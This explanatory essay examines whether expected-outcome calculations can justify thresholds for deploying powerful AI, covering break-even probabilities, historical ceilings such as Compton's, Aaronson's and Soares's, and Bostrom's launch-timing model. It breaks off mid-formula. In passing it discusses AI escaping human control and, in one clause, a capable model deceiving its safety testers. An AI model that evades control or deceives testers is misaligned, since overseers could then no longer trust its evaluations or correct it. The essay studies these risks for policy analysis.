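# Whether expected outcomes can justify thresholds for deploying powerful AI

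## Deployment thresholds and what it takes to justify one by outcomes

A company that has trained an artificial intelligence (AI) model has to decide whether to deploy it, which means making it available outside the team that built it. The company can put the model into a product, sell access over the internet, give it to a few chosen customers, or publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) so that anyone can run a copy. A deployment threshold is a stated level of risk or capability above which a company or regulator will forbid a release or allow it only with safeguards. The usual defence of such a threshold is that the likely benefits of deployment outweigh the likely harm below it but not above it. It is an open question whether anyone can defend a threshold by expected outcomes in this way without first settling what is ultimately good, and whether a real decision-maker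 could use the defence to decide what to do.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats release as a "go/no-go" decision and describes two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is defined by a probability and a severity of harm. One might require that a release not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is defined by something the model can do, such as giving usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, and serves as a proxy for risk. AI companies have relied on capability thresholds partly because capabilities are easier to test than risks are to estimate. But how dangerous a capability is depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared, so a capability threshold needs a further argument to connect it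 with harm.

Koessler and colleagues also observe that risk thresholds draw most strongly on the principle of utility, since they concern harms and benefits rather than processes or individual liberties. They add that people who adopt a criterion for acceptable risk rarely state the ethical viewpoint behind it. Here, that viewpoint is consequence-based reasoning, or judging a choice only by its outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. The corresponding family of moral theories is consequentialism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, classic consequentialists deny that anything other than consequences, such as having promised yesterday to do the act, bears directly on whether an act is right. On this view, breaking a promise matters only because of the harm it does.

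Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, express this idea as a formula. For each available action, the formula multiplies the value of each possible future by its probability given that action, then adds up the results. The best action is the one with the highest total. In this framework, rival deontological theories restrict the list of available actions, excluding some however well they would turn out. For example, someone who holds that nobody may impose a risk of death on people who have not agreed to it would rule out any action that does so, whatever its estimated benefits.

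Only expected consequences, which weight outcomes by probability, are useful for a threshold, because a company has to apply it before it knows how the release will go. The encyclopedia's example is Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, after which the bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Alice did the right thing judged by expected consequences but the wrong thing, though blamelessly, judged by actual ones.

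### The break-even probability

Take the simplest case, in which a company can release a model or hold it back, and a release ends either in success or in catastrophe. Let S be the value of the world if the company does not deploy, G its value if the company deploys and all goes well, and C its value after a catastrophe, with C below S and S below G. Let p be the probability of catastrophe given deployment. The expected value of deploying is (1 − p)G + pC, so deploying beats holding back when

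(1 − p)G + pC > S.

Multiplying out the left side gives G − p(G − C) > S, and rearranging gives

p < (G − S)/(G − C).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, p*, the chance of catastrophe at which deploying and not deploying have equal expected value. Suppose S = 1, G = 1.05 and C = 0, so that success makes the world 5% better and catastrophe leaves nothing of value. Then p* = 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. At that probability, deploying yields 1.05 about 95.2% of the time and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 1, the same as not deploying.

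The same result has a more telling form. Call G − S the gain and S − C the loss. Then

p* = 1/(1 + loss/gain).

In the example, the loss is twenty times the gain, so p* is one in 21. Only this ratio affects p*, so multiplying all three values by a thousand, or adding a hundred to each, leaves it unchanged. Changing the ratio can move it a great deal. If success would double the value of the world, p* is 50%. If success again adds 5% but catastrophe means a future worse than no future, say C = −1, p* falls to 2.4%.

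The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a choice of holidays to show where such ratios come from. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find out how close Bangkok comes to Cardiff, we offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she no longer cares whether she gets the lottery or Bangkok. If that happens at three in four, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If we replace Amsterdam with catastrophe, Bangkok with the world without the release, and Cardiff with a successful release, the same ratio gives a break-even probability of catastrophe, p*, of one in four. So p* measures where the world without the release lies between the other two. But if a company works out its values by asking itself which gambles it would accept, citing those values as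 its reason for accepting the gamble would be circular.

Medicine has a similar formula. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease should treat when its probability exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. The paper then adds a weight for how the patient rates the harms of treatment against those of the disease. Under its equation, a patient who considers a bleed caused by anticoagulant drugs twice as bad as a blood clot needs twice as high a probability of disease before treatment is worthwhile as a patient who considers them equally bad. The right decision may therefore differ between the two patients even when the drug and trial data are the same. However,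 the patient whose values set the threshold is also the one who would suffer the bleed or clot, whereas no single person bears the consequences of an AI release.

S, the value of not deploying, falls if a rival will release a similar model anyway, because holding back then also carries some chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 3%, S drops from 1 to 0.97, and p* rises to 0.08/1.05, about 7.6%. The company should then look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists or would exist anyway. In this case the release could add up to about 4.6 percentage points without bringing the total risk above p*. This calculation treats release as a single event. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concedes that AI far beyond human ability may arrive through gradual advances and deployments, but he also models a single launch because it shows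 the structure more clearly and he expects the lessons to carry over.

### Which account of ends the calculation requires

The algebra works with any numbers for S, G and C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism mentions the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, which is absurd but consequentialist in form. A company could use that theory to set the numbers and still get a well-defined p*. Thoma notes that people often read expected utility theory, the formal theory behind the calculation, as an account of taking the right means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality* (Railton 1984) points out that someone who adopts consequentialism has not adopted a particular morality until she says what the good is. Someone therefore has to supply an account of what is good. How complete that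 account must be depends on what "an ultimate account of ends" means, and people use such phrases for at least three different things.

One way to compare outcomes is to use a theory of what is good for its own sake. Hedonists count only pleasure and the absence of pain, others count the satisfaction of preferences, and Railton proposes a weighted list that includes happiness, knowledge, autonomy, solidarity and beauty. The choice of theory can determine whether a release is justified. Suppose a successful release leaves people living in comfort while machines make every important decision. A hedonist may put the value of this outcome, G, far above the value of not releasing, S. Someone who gives autonomy great weight may put G below S, in which case the risk threshold, p*, is negative and no risk is low enough to justify the release. But setting a threshold doesn't require a complete theory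 of the good, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. A hedonist and a pluralist who both think the loss is about twenty times the gain will set the same threshold for different reasons. If the estimated risk were one in a million, they could disagree about the ratio by a factor of thousands and both approve the release.

Whose good counts is a separate question, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* treats it under its own heading. It is easy to settle by default, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of a race to build artificial general intelligence, shows. In its purely economic condition for deployment, the leading developer goes ahead when the net present value of doing so is positive after subtracting the expected cost of ruin. This is a break-even calculation like the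 one above, but it counts only the developer's own gains and losses. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion expects a release to raise its value to $1.5 trillion if all goes well and to reduce it to nothing if it does not. Its p* is then one in three, a threshold that leaves out everyone outside the firm who would die in the catastrophe.

Adding up how much an outcome matters to everyone in a population requires an assumption about how to compare people, because their preferences alone don't show whether it matters more to one person than to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory explains that two people can have exactly the same preferences over every holiday and every lottery, even though one would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Card and Smith conclude that no evaluation function is universally acceptable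 and that any way of valuing outcomes is "inherently contested and political".

For catastrophic risk, the most important disagreement is over how to count people who do not yet exist. On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter only insofar as they are better or worse for particular people, here those now alive. On the impersonal view, outcomes matter by the total good they contain, including the lives of people who may never exist. Human extinction is a vastly greater loss on the impersonal view because it includes the loss of every later generation. This does not by itself lower p*, which depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, because a success that made the long future larger or safer would also increase the gain. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, and his simplest model is the break-even formula with expected years of life as the unit and C set to zero.

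"An ultimate account of ends" can also mean a metaethical account, which explains why anything is good at all. Such an account might hold, for example, that there are facts about value whatever anyone thinks, or that calling something good expresses an attitude. The formula doesn't require an answer to that question. Two officials who disagree about whether moral facts exist, but who give S, G and C the same values, will get the same p*. Railton leaves what he calls "deep and troubling questions" about the nature of values unanswered and still offers a tentative list of goods to weigh. Metaethics may still affect how strong a claim it is to call a threshold justified. An official who thinks that value judgements express attitudes might say only that the threshold is justified to people who share her attitudes.

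An outcome-based threshold therefore depends on a partial answer to what is good and whose good counts. That answer must be specific enough to fix the ratio of loss to gain, or at least to bound it, but it doesn't require a metaethical theory.

### A standard of rightness and a rule for deciding

Even with the values in place, a company may have no idea whether p is above or below p*. Critics have long made the same complaint about utilitarianism in general, that nobody can do the calculations. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such critics confuse an account of what makes acts right (a criterion of rightness) with a procedure for making decisions. The criterion can be correct even if nobody can apply it at the moment of decision. For example, total return is the measure of a good investment, but the best way to invest may be to buy an index fund and leave it alone.

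Railton calls the two ideas objective consequentialism, which says that the right act is the one that would in fact most promote the good, and subjective consequentialism, which says that one should try to work out which act that is and then do it. They can conflict, because in some emergencies the best outcome requires acting too fast to deliberate about outcomes. A person who cares about results therefore has reason to train herself to act without deliberating about them. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should in general recommend a decision procedure dominated by rules, but warns that doing so can be problematic if they give rules no part in what makes acts right.

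Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies define risk thresholds as the principled foundation, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then decide mainly by the capability thresholds. The capability thresholds serve as a practical rule for meeting the criterion that the risk thresholds set.

However, Bales's reply helps a moral theory more than it helps a threshold. A theory of rightness can be true even if it doesn't help anyone make practical decisions, but a company adopts a threshold in order to decide something. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes a threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no decision. Moving the risk estimate to an earlier stage helps only if somebody can make it at that stage. A company that picks a capability threshold because it should keep risk below 4.8% has still estimated a risk, though with more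 time and perhaps better advice.

To guide action, a threshold must let a real decision-maker work out which option to take from the information at hand, and a number alone is not enough for that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that anyone who states a probability of catastrophe must define the event, the deployment context and the time period, and give the evidence and assumptions behind the figure. "A 2% risk of disaster" does none of this. The paper also notes that gradual institutional change could permanently deprive people of meaningful agency without the defined catastrophe ever occurring, an outcome that a simple split between catastrophe and success would count as success. The break-even formula also requires a baseline, meaning the alternative to deployment, and the ratio of loss to gain.

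The estimate of p also has to be precise enough to show which side of the threshold it falls on, though it may not need to be very precise. Ethics Unwrapped, a project at the University of Texas, doubts that the evidence about AI's benefits and dangers can support an informed utilitarian judgement on whether to keep developing it at the current pace. Whether the evidence is too thin depends partly on where the threshold lies. If p* is 4.8%, experts whose estimates range from 0.01% to 1% agree on the decision even though they differ by up to a factor of a hundred. If their estimates range from 1% to 20%, they fall on both sides of the threshold, so the formula doesn't settle the decision. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves examines the more radical worry that people may have no justified view on which of two acts has the better overall consequences.

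Medicine gives some idea of how hard it is to put such thresholds into practice, even with data from trials and millions of patients. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have made little use of the original threshold model because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones at which they actually treat. AI companies have far less data and a stake in the answer. Fixing a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but Koessler and colleagues point out that it also gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. They recommend that, for now, companies and regulators use risk thresholds as one consideration among several, not as the sole basis of a strict rule.

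## Fixed ceilings on the chance of catastrophe: the Trinity test, Aaronson's 2% and Soares's 50%

Instead of working out a break-even probability for every release, a company can adopt a fixed ceiling, a chance of catastrophe above which it will not go ahead whatever it expects to gain. The ceilings that people quote in debates about powerful AI range from three in a million to one in two. The lowest comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

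### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can release energy when they fuse. Before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that one might heat the surrounding air enough to start such fusion, which would heat the next layer of air, and so on around the planet. The hydrogen in seawater raised the same worry. According to Philip Ball's *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* in Nautilus, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan in July 1943 to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the bomb project.

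Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the energy that heated air would gain through fusion with the energy it would lose. A burn can spread only if each newly heated region gains more than it loses. The main loss is radiation from fast-moving electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. They found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, but heating enough air to those temperatures would have taken bombs far larger than any then under consideration. Even then, electrons would have lost further energy to light, which would have stopped the reaction.

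They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was less likely still. They also noted that even a burn that died out within a few hundred metres might be catastrophic worldwide, through ground shock and radioactive contamination. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* regards their analysis as a fairly definitive refutation, but highlights their admission of a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They ended by calling for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

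In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares that sentence with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the model probably could not yet replicate on its own and gather resources, added that the risks needed further research, and released it. The Manhattan Project likewise went ahead with the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, on 16 July 1945.

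The surviving report dates from 1946, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* points out, so its closing caution can't show what the physicists believed on the day of the test. This weakens the comparison. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled that Oppenheimer had considered the danger of igniting the atmosphere by 1942 and that calculations then showed it to be impossible. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets, hours before the test, on whether it would destroy the world. Bethe gave his account decades later, knowing that the atmosphere had not ignited, but Fermi's joke is more consistent with that account than with real doubt at the laboratory.

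### Where "three in a million" comes from

In 1959 the novelist Pearl S. Buck published an article about a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In her account, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had been above about three in a million, and that it came out slightly lower. He also said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

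Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific background, had misunderstood Compton. Ball adds in Nautilus that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. But *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* notes that Compton apparently never corrected Buck, though he could easily have done so, and infers that he did make the statement. Even if he did, the number is hard to connect with the physics. Comparing energy gained with energy lost gives a ratio, and turning that into a probability requires a judgement about how likely the inputs are to be wrong. Compton may have made such a judgement, but Buck's article doesn't explain how.

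Later writers have also altered the figure. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Compton's odds as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who campaigns for AI safety, has tried to revive Compton's calculation for AI. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three of his students define the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. They call the Compton story apocryphal and put his figure at three in a hundred thousand, ten times higher than Buck's. Tegmark told The Guardian (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025) that he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He wants companies to calculate the constant before they release such systems, and hopes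 that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

Tegmark's Compton constant is an estimate of risk, whereas Compton's three in a million was a limit on how much risk to accept. Tegmark's proposal doesn't set a limit. That may hardly matter if a company calculates a constant of 90%, since almost nobody would accept that risk, but a company that calculates 1% or 5% would still need a limit to decide whether the risk was too high.

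### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was working on safety at OpenAI when he wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. The essay defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as they have answers. Aaronson says his own might be as high as 2%.

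Aaronson's reason is curiosity. He suggests that a language model clever enough to be terrifying might also prove theorems that people can't, find the quantum theory of gravity or explain consciousness. He would not want the answers if humanity died immediately afterwards, but he would accept a small chance of losing everything to get them. He is reasoning from consequences, though with an unusual goal. If 2% is his break-even probability, he considers losing humanity's future 49 times as bad as having the answers is good. Someone who values knowledge only for what people can do with it might put the ratio in the millions.

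Häggström defines the parameter differently from *Should GPT exist?*, as the extinction risk below which one would not halt AI development. He says Aaronson's reason is that AI may save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson did soon make a related argument in a second essay, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he complains that readers had mistaken the risk he would tolerate for a forecast. He then estimates a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it will play a central part in saving humanity. Even without AI, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from nuclear war, climate change or other causes well above 2%. On balance he favours proceeding with extreme caution.

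Aaronson's estimate of the risk equals the 2% he would tolerate, so he is exactly at his ceiling. The chance that AI will save humanity decides the question for him. If AI destroys humanity in 2% of possible futures and saves it in another 2% where it would otherwise have died, the total risk of extinction is the same with AI as without it, and humanity also gets answers to the great questions. He is at the limit if the ceiling applies to the risk AI causes, but below it if the ceiling applies to the net risk AI adds, which is zero in this example.

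Aaronson's 2% forecast is itself rough. In *On being wrong about AI*, he jokes that he got it by taking the geometric mean (about 2.2%) of the roughly 50% that his friends in the "rationalist" community, which has long worried about AI, might consider sane and the roughly 0.1% that his other friends might.

### A 50% bar for "safe" AGI

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, uses a much higher figure. Following the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, he counts an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "safe" if deploying it has at most a 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

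Soares applies the definition only to an AGI powerful enough to end the period of acute risk, meaning the time during which somebody might build an AGI that destroys humanity. A chatbot that can do nothing dangerous would meet the definition trivially. He thinks a team able to reduce such an AGI's chance of catastrophe to 50% would probably have solved most of the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and could then reduce the risk much further with little extra difficulty. He doesn't expect proofs of safety and doesn't think it fruitful to push for them.

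Soares compares the situation to finding a probabilistic circuit, which uses random numbers and gives the right answer with some probability. If a circuit is right 51% of the time, one can run it repeatedly and take the majority answer. By a standard approximation, about 13,500 runs raise the accuracy to 99%. This works because the errors are independent and a wrong run does no harm. Copies of an AGI, however, might all share one flaw, and nobody can repeat a launch that has killed most of humanity. Soares means the comparison only loosely, and his claim may hold for a different reason. Cutting the risk from near-certain disaster to 50% may take most of the knowledge needed to cut it further, though this is a guess about an unsolved research problem.

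One reader asked whether Soares would really be willing to release an AI with a 25% chance of killing over a billion people, or whether he meant only that a team that had got that far could easily go further. Another participant said he meant the second, which would make 50% a research milestone and not a threshold for launching. Another reader defended the figure more directly, arguing that AGI is coming whether people want it or not and will by default kill everyone, so a 50% chance of losing "only" a billion people would be a great improvement.

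The second defence makes 50% look strict. Suppose that without a launch there is a 90% chance that someone else's AGI destroys humanity, and that a successful launch removes that danger. If success is worth 1 and destruction 0, holding back is worth 0.1, so launching has the higher expected value whenever its own risk of destroying humanity is below 90%. But the team may be able to make its launch safer by waiting. If two more years of work would cut the launch risk from 50% to 10%, with a 20% chance that a rival destroys the world in the meantime, waiting gives a 72% chance of success (0.8 × 0.9), against 50% for launching at once. Whether 50% is acceptable therefore depends on how fast the risk is falling and how dangerous the delay is.

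Another reader objected that a 50% chance of killing nearly everyone makes no sense, because an AGI will either protect almost all of humanity or wipe it out. The reply was that an all-or-nothing outcome can still be uncertain. For example, neural network training starts from random numbers, and one can imagine that half of the possible starting points lead to an AGI that preserves humanity and the other half to one that destroys it.

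One reader expected that a major catastrophe from the first AGI would lead the world to shut the technology down for good. Someone answered that governments keep funding dangerous technologies that promise a decisive advantage, and that they found nuclear weapons more attractive once the weapons' power was clear. This dispute matters for a threshold that counts deaths above a billion, because a catastrophe that humanity survives and learns from is far less bad than the first in a series.

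### Why the ceilings differ by five orders of magnitude

Soares's 50% is about 167,000 times Compton's three in a million. The table gives the ratio of loss to gain that each ceiling implies if it is read as a break-even probability. That reading is doubtful for Soares, whose number may be only a milestone.

| Ceiling | Catastrophe | Alternative to going ahead | What success would bring | Loss divided by gain |
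|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compton, three in a million | The Earth vaporised | Possible Nazi victory | An atomic bomb | About 333,000 |
| Aaronson, 2% | Existential catastrophe | Life without the answers | Answers to humanity's greatest questions | 49 |
| Soares, 50% | Over a billion deaths | Probable destruction by another AGI | An end to acute risk, then a near-optimal future | 1 |

The ceilings differ partly because Compton and Soares compare the risk with different alternatives. Compton thought that even slavery under the Nazis was better than a real chance of ending mankind, so he considered a world without the bomb far better than catastrophe. Soares expects humanity to destroy itself with misaligned AGI if things go on as they are, so he considers a world without safe AGI little better than catastrophe. Two people with the same values who disagreed about this forecast would set very different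 ceilings.

The other part comes from different goals. Soares's goal is for AI to bring about near-optimal outcomes over the long term, rather than safety itself. He thinks it critically important that humanity eventually build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because better thinking would make better use of the universe's resources. On this view, a world that stays safe forever without superintelligence loses nearly everything of value, as a catastrophe would. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive may think such a world loses little. She would put its value well above the halfway point between catastrophe and success, and so set her ceiling well below 50%.

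A fixed ceiling also goes out of date when the baseline changes. When Compton and Oppenheimer talked, they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany surrendered two months before Trinity, but nobody seems to have suggested revising the ceiling. By July 1945, postponing the test would have meant, among other things, that President Truman opened the Potsdam negotiations with the Soviet Union and Britain without knowing whether he had a working bomb. If the gain from the test had shrunk tenfold, the break-even probability would have fallen by about the same factor, to three in ten million.

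The choice of baseline causes more trouble when several companies make it separately. Suppose five companies are each about to release a system built by the same method, and there is a 10% chance that the method has a flaw that will cause a catastrophe as soon as any of the systems is released. Each company reasons that the other four will release anyway, so its own marginal risk is zero. All five can then meet a ceiling of three in a million on marginal risk while humanity runs a 10% risk. If each instead measures risk against a world in which nobody releases, all five find 10% and hold back. But a company that holds back while the others release gives up its gains and prevents nothing. Marginal risk correctly measures the effect of one company's choice, so a ceiling on it cannot limit the risk that all of them create together.

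### Many releases under one ceiling

Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable again for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for new versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After a few dozen releases, he says, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls from 50.3% after 34 releases to 49.3% after 35.

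The objection applies to a company that treats 2% as the acceptable risk for each release, but not to Aaronson's own definition. His 2% is the total risk he would accept for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, which can happen only once. Spread evenly over 35 releases, that total allows each a risk of about 0.058%, or one chance in 1,700. Someone would then have to divide the total among rival companies in several countries and decide in advance how many releases there will be.

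The figure of 35 also depends on the risks being independent. If the 2% is the probability that all systems of a certain kind are deadly, a first release that goes well shows that they are not, and the total risk stays at 2% however many follow. Real releases presumably fall between these cases. A model that behaves well is some evidence about the next one, but the next one is usually more capable, so the evidence may not carry over.

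The same difficulty arises over time, even with a single system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* considers a case where humans risk permanently losing control at regular intervals, and notes that the chance of keeping control then falls exponentially. If the risk is 1% on each occasion, the chance of still being in control after ten years is 90% with one occasion a year and 30% with one a month. So a ceiling of 1% per occasion means little unless the frequency of the occasions is also specified.

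Physicists have made a similar mistake. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on legal attempts to stop particle colliders that some people feared might destroy the Earth, describes safety calculations by a team at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Even if correct, the calculations showed only that the collider was unlikely to destroy the Earth very early in a hypothetical long run. The probability of destruction over the whole run could still be high. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that by this reasoning the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would count as "safe" even if it would probably destroy the Earth after five years.

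### Expected deaths and very small probabilities

One could try to derive a ceiling from the expected number of deaths. Häggström considers a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. In a population of eight billion, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". By the same arithmetic, the expected toll in today's population would be 24,000 at Compton's ceiling and 160 million at Aaronson's.

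Counting future people makes the expected death toll far larger. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth, which turns the one-in-a-million risk into ten billion expected deaths. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume that humanity settles other galaxies or runs minds on computers, give an expected toll in the trillions even at a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Häggström thinks that crossing a street has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. Taking these expected tolls literally would therefore rule out everyday actions such as leaving the house.

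This is a version of the problem with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs every earthly cost. A large enough outcome dominates the calculation even when it is very unlikely, and decision theorists have not agreed on how to handle this. Häggström gives the 8,000 deaths "very serious weight" but declines to forbid the release on that basis alone, or to calculate how large a benefit would justify it. He also avoids arguments about the far future, which he considers an impractical detour when AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030.

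Ignoring every probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million, is a mistake because small risks add up. A million independent acts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, together have a 63% chance of doing so, yet someone who applied the cutoff to each act would object to none of them. A cutoff on the total risk from a whole programme of releases might still be defensible, but a company could not apply it to one release without knowing about the rest. The street-crossing argument shows a problem with using expected outcomes at probabilities around 10⁻³⁰. One in a million is vastly larger, and the argument leaves open whether the figure of 8,000 is also mistaken.

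The calculation must also include the benefits of the release. If the release would save more than 8,000 lives, for example through better medicine, the same method that seemed to rule it out would justify it, at least on the person-affecting view. As an example of the harm caution can do, Aaronson argues in *Should GPT exist?* that campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who felt certain they were saving the world, forced it to rely more on fossil fuels and so helped cause the present climate crisis.

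### When the risk analysis is itself wrong

Very low ceilings face a further problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). A calculated risk is the risk given that the calculation is sound. The full probability of catastrophe has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

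Suppose physicists calculate a risk of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Such analyses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if this one does, the risk is 1%. The possibility that the analysis is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵. The total is about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the calculated figure and more than three times Compton's ceiling. A more precise calculation would not help, because nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the analysis is flawed.

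Ord and his colleagues give an example of a mistaken prediction from Los Alamos, the laboratory that had ruled out atmospheric ignition. Its designers predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in March 1954, would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb and supplied most of its energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. Bethe's statement that ignition is "simply impossible" concerns the physics, but a decision to go ahead must also account for the chance that physicists who say such things have missed something.

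The result depends heavily on how high the risk is if the analysis fails, and that number has to come from judgement. Bethe said he had not believed in ignition "from the first minute", before he saw any detailed calculation. If he would have put the risk at one in a million with no analysis, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw adds only 10⁻⁹ to the total risk. A second, independent argument also helps, provided either one is enough to show that the risk is tiny. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Scientists assessing the Large Hadron Collider at CERN used additional arguments in this way.

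AI developers have much less to rely on. Häggström judges the present risk to be well into double-digit percentages and says that developers must show it is small before deployment. Suppose the risk is 10% if a company's safety analysis is worthless and negligible if the analysis is sound. To get below Compton's three in a million, the analysis may have no more than about a 1 in 33,000 chance of being worthless. That is hard to imagine given Häggström's doubts about safety testing, which are that no finite set of tests covers everything users will do and that a capable model might deceive its testers. Aaronson's 2% limit allows a one-in-five chance that the analysis is worthless. Soares's 50% limit would allow the release with no analysis at all. Soares himself is far more pessimistic about the risk, but even if it were 90% without a sound analysis, an analysis with a 50% chance of being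 worthless would bring it down to 45%, which is under his limit.

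## Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence

In February 2026, Bostrom published a model in which launching superintelligence raises the life expectancy of people now alive even if the risk of killing them all is as high as 97%, a higher figure than Soares's 50%. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper shocked those who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing the risk of human extinction.

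Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it, whereas some campaigners compare it to Russian roulette. The patient's disease represents ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day, so not building superintelligence isn't safe either. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view throughout.

### Forty years against 1,400

Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average living person roughly 40 more years without superintelligence. He then supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate people would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and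 a launch kills everyone at once with probability p, then launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which means p < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1%.

In the break-even formula, the gain of 1,360 years is 34 times the loss of 40, so p* is 34/35, or about 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, p* would be 33.3%, or 66.7% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

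In the model, death is the worst possible outcome. Several readers objected that a badly aligned AI, or one that obeys a few cruel people, might keep everyone else alive in misery. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years of life, each as bad as a year after a successful launch would be good, p* would fall to about 49%. Bostrom also notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and concludes that the tolerable chance of misalignment could therefore be as high as 100%, though this would require the survivors to do well. If a misaligned AI killed half of humanity, the other half would need an average of more than 80 further years each to make up for the loss.

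### Waiting for a safer launch

Nobody has to choose between now and never, and safety research might make a later launch less dangerous. In Bostrom's first timing model, people die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r. Someone alive today can then expect this many more years if the launch comes at time t:

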